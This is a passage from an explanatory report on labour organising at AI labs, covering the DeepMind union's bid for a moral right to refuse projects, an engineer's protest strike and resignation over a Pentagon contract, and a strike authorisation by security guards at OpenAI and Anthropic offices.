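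The organisers want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Depending on the wording, someone who objects to making Gemini more capable might also be able to use it. But DeepMind's management argues that the union may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which technologies people work on. If that is correct, staff could win the ballot and still have no right to refuse.

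Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who helped to organise the union, went on strike alone in April. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She resigned in October, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she left over military contracts, not fear of an AI apocalypse. Liguori later said that she and her colleagues should have gone on strike.

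In September, about 14,000 security guards authorised a strike over unfair labour practices, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They included guards at the Californian offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, who work for outside agencies rather than for the labs.

One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at American labs worry more about extinction than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement there. Liguori thinks researchers have a lot of leverage because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need people to maintain them continuously, though she added that she was "not saying we are close to a strike."
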